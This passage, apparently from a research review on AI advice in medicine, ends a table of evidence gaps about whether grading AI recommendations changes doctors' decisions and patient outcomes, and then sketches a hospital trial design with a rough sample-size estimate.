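| Reliance | How often people follow hedged or explained AI answers | Whether a grade changes which recommendations doctors follow |
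| Decisions | Intended treatment in written cases, and real consultations after patients used a chatbot | Real decisions after the same AI advice with and without a grade |
| Patient outcomes | Not measured in the trial of guideline recommendations or the experiments on ranges, labels and hedges | Whether patients do better, or more often get the treatment they would choose when fully informed |

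A hospital trial could fill several of these gaps by giving doctors the same AI recommendation with or without its grade. It would need to include both strong and weak recommendations, because grades could do harm if they made doctors hesitate over both. For weak recommendations, researchers could explain the options to each patient afterwards and ask which they would have chosen. If 70% of patients normally got the treatment they preferred, detecting a rise to 80% would take about 300 patients in each group, and more if many of them shared a doctor. Detecting a difference in deaths or complications would probably take a much larger trial.
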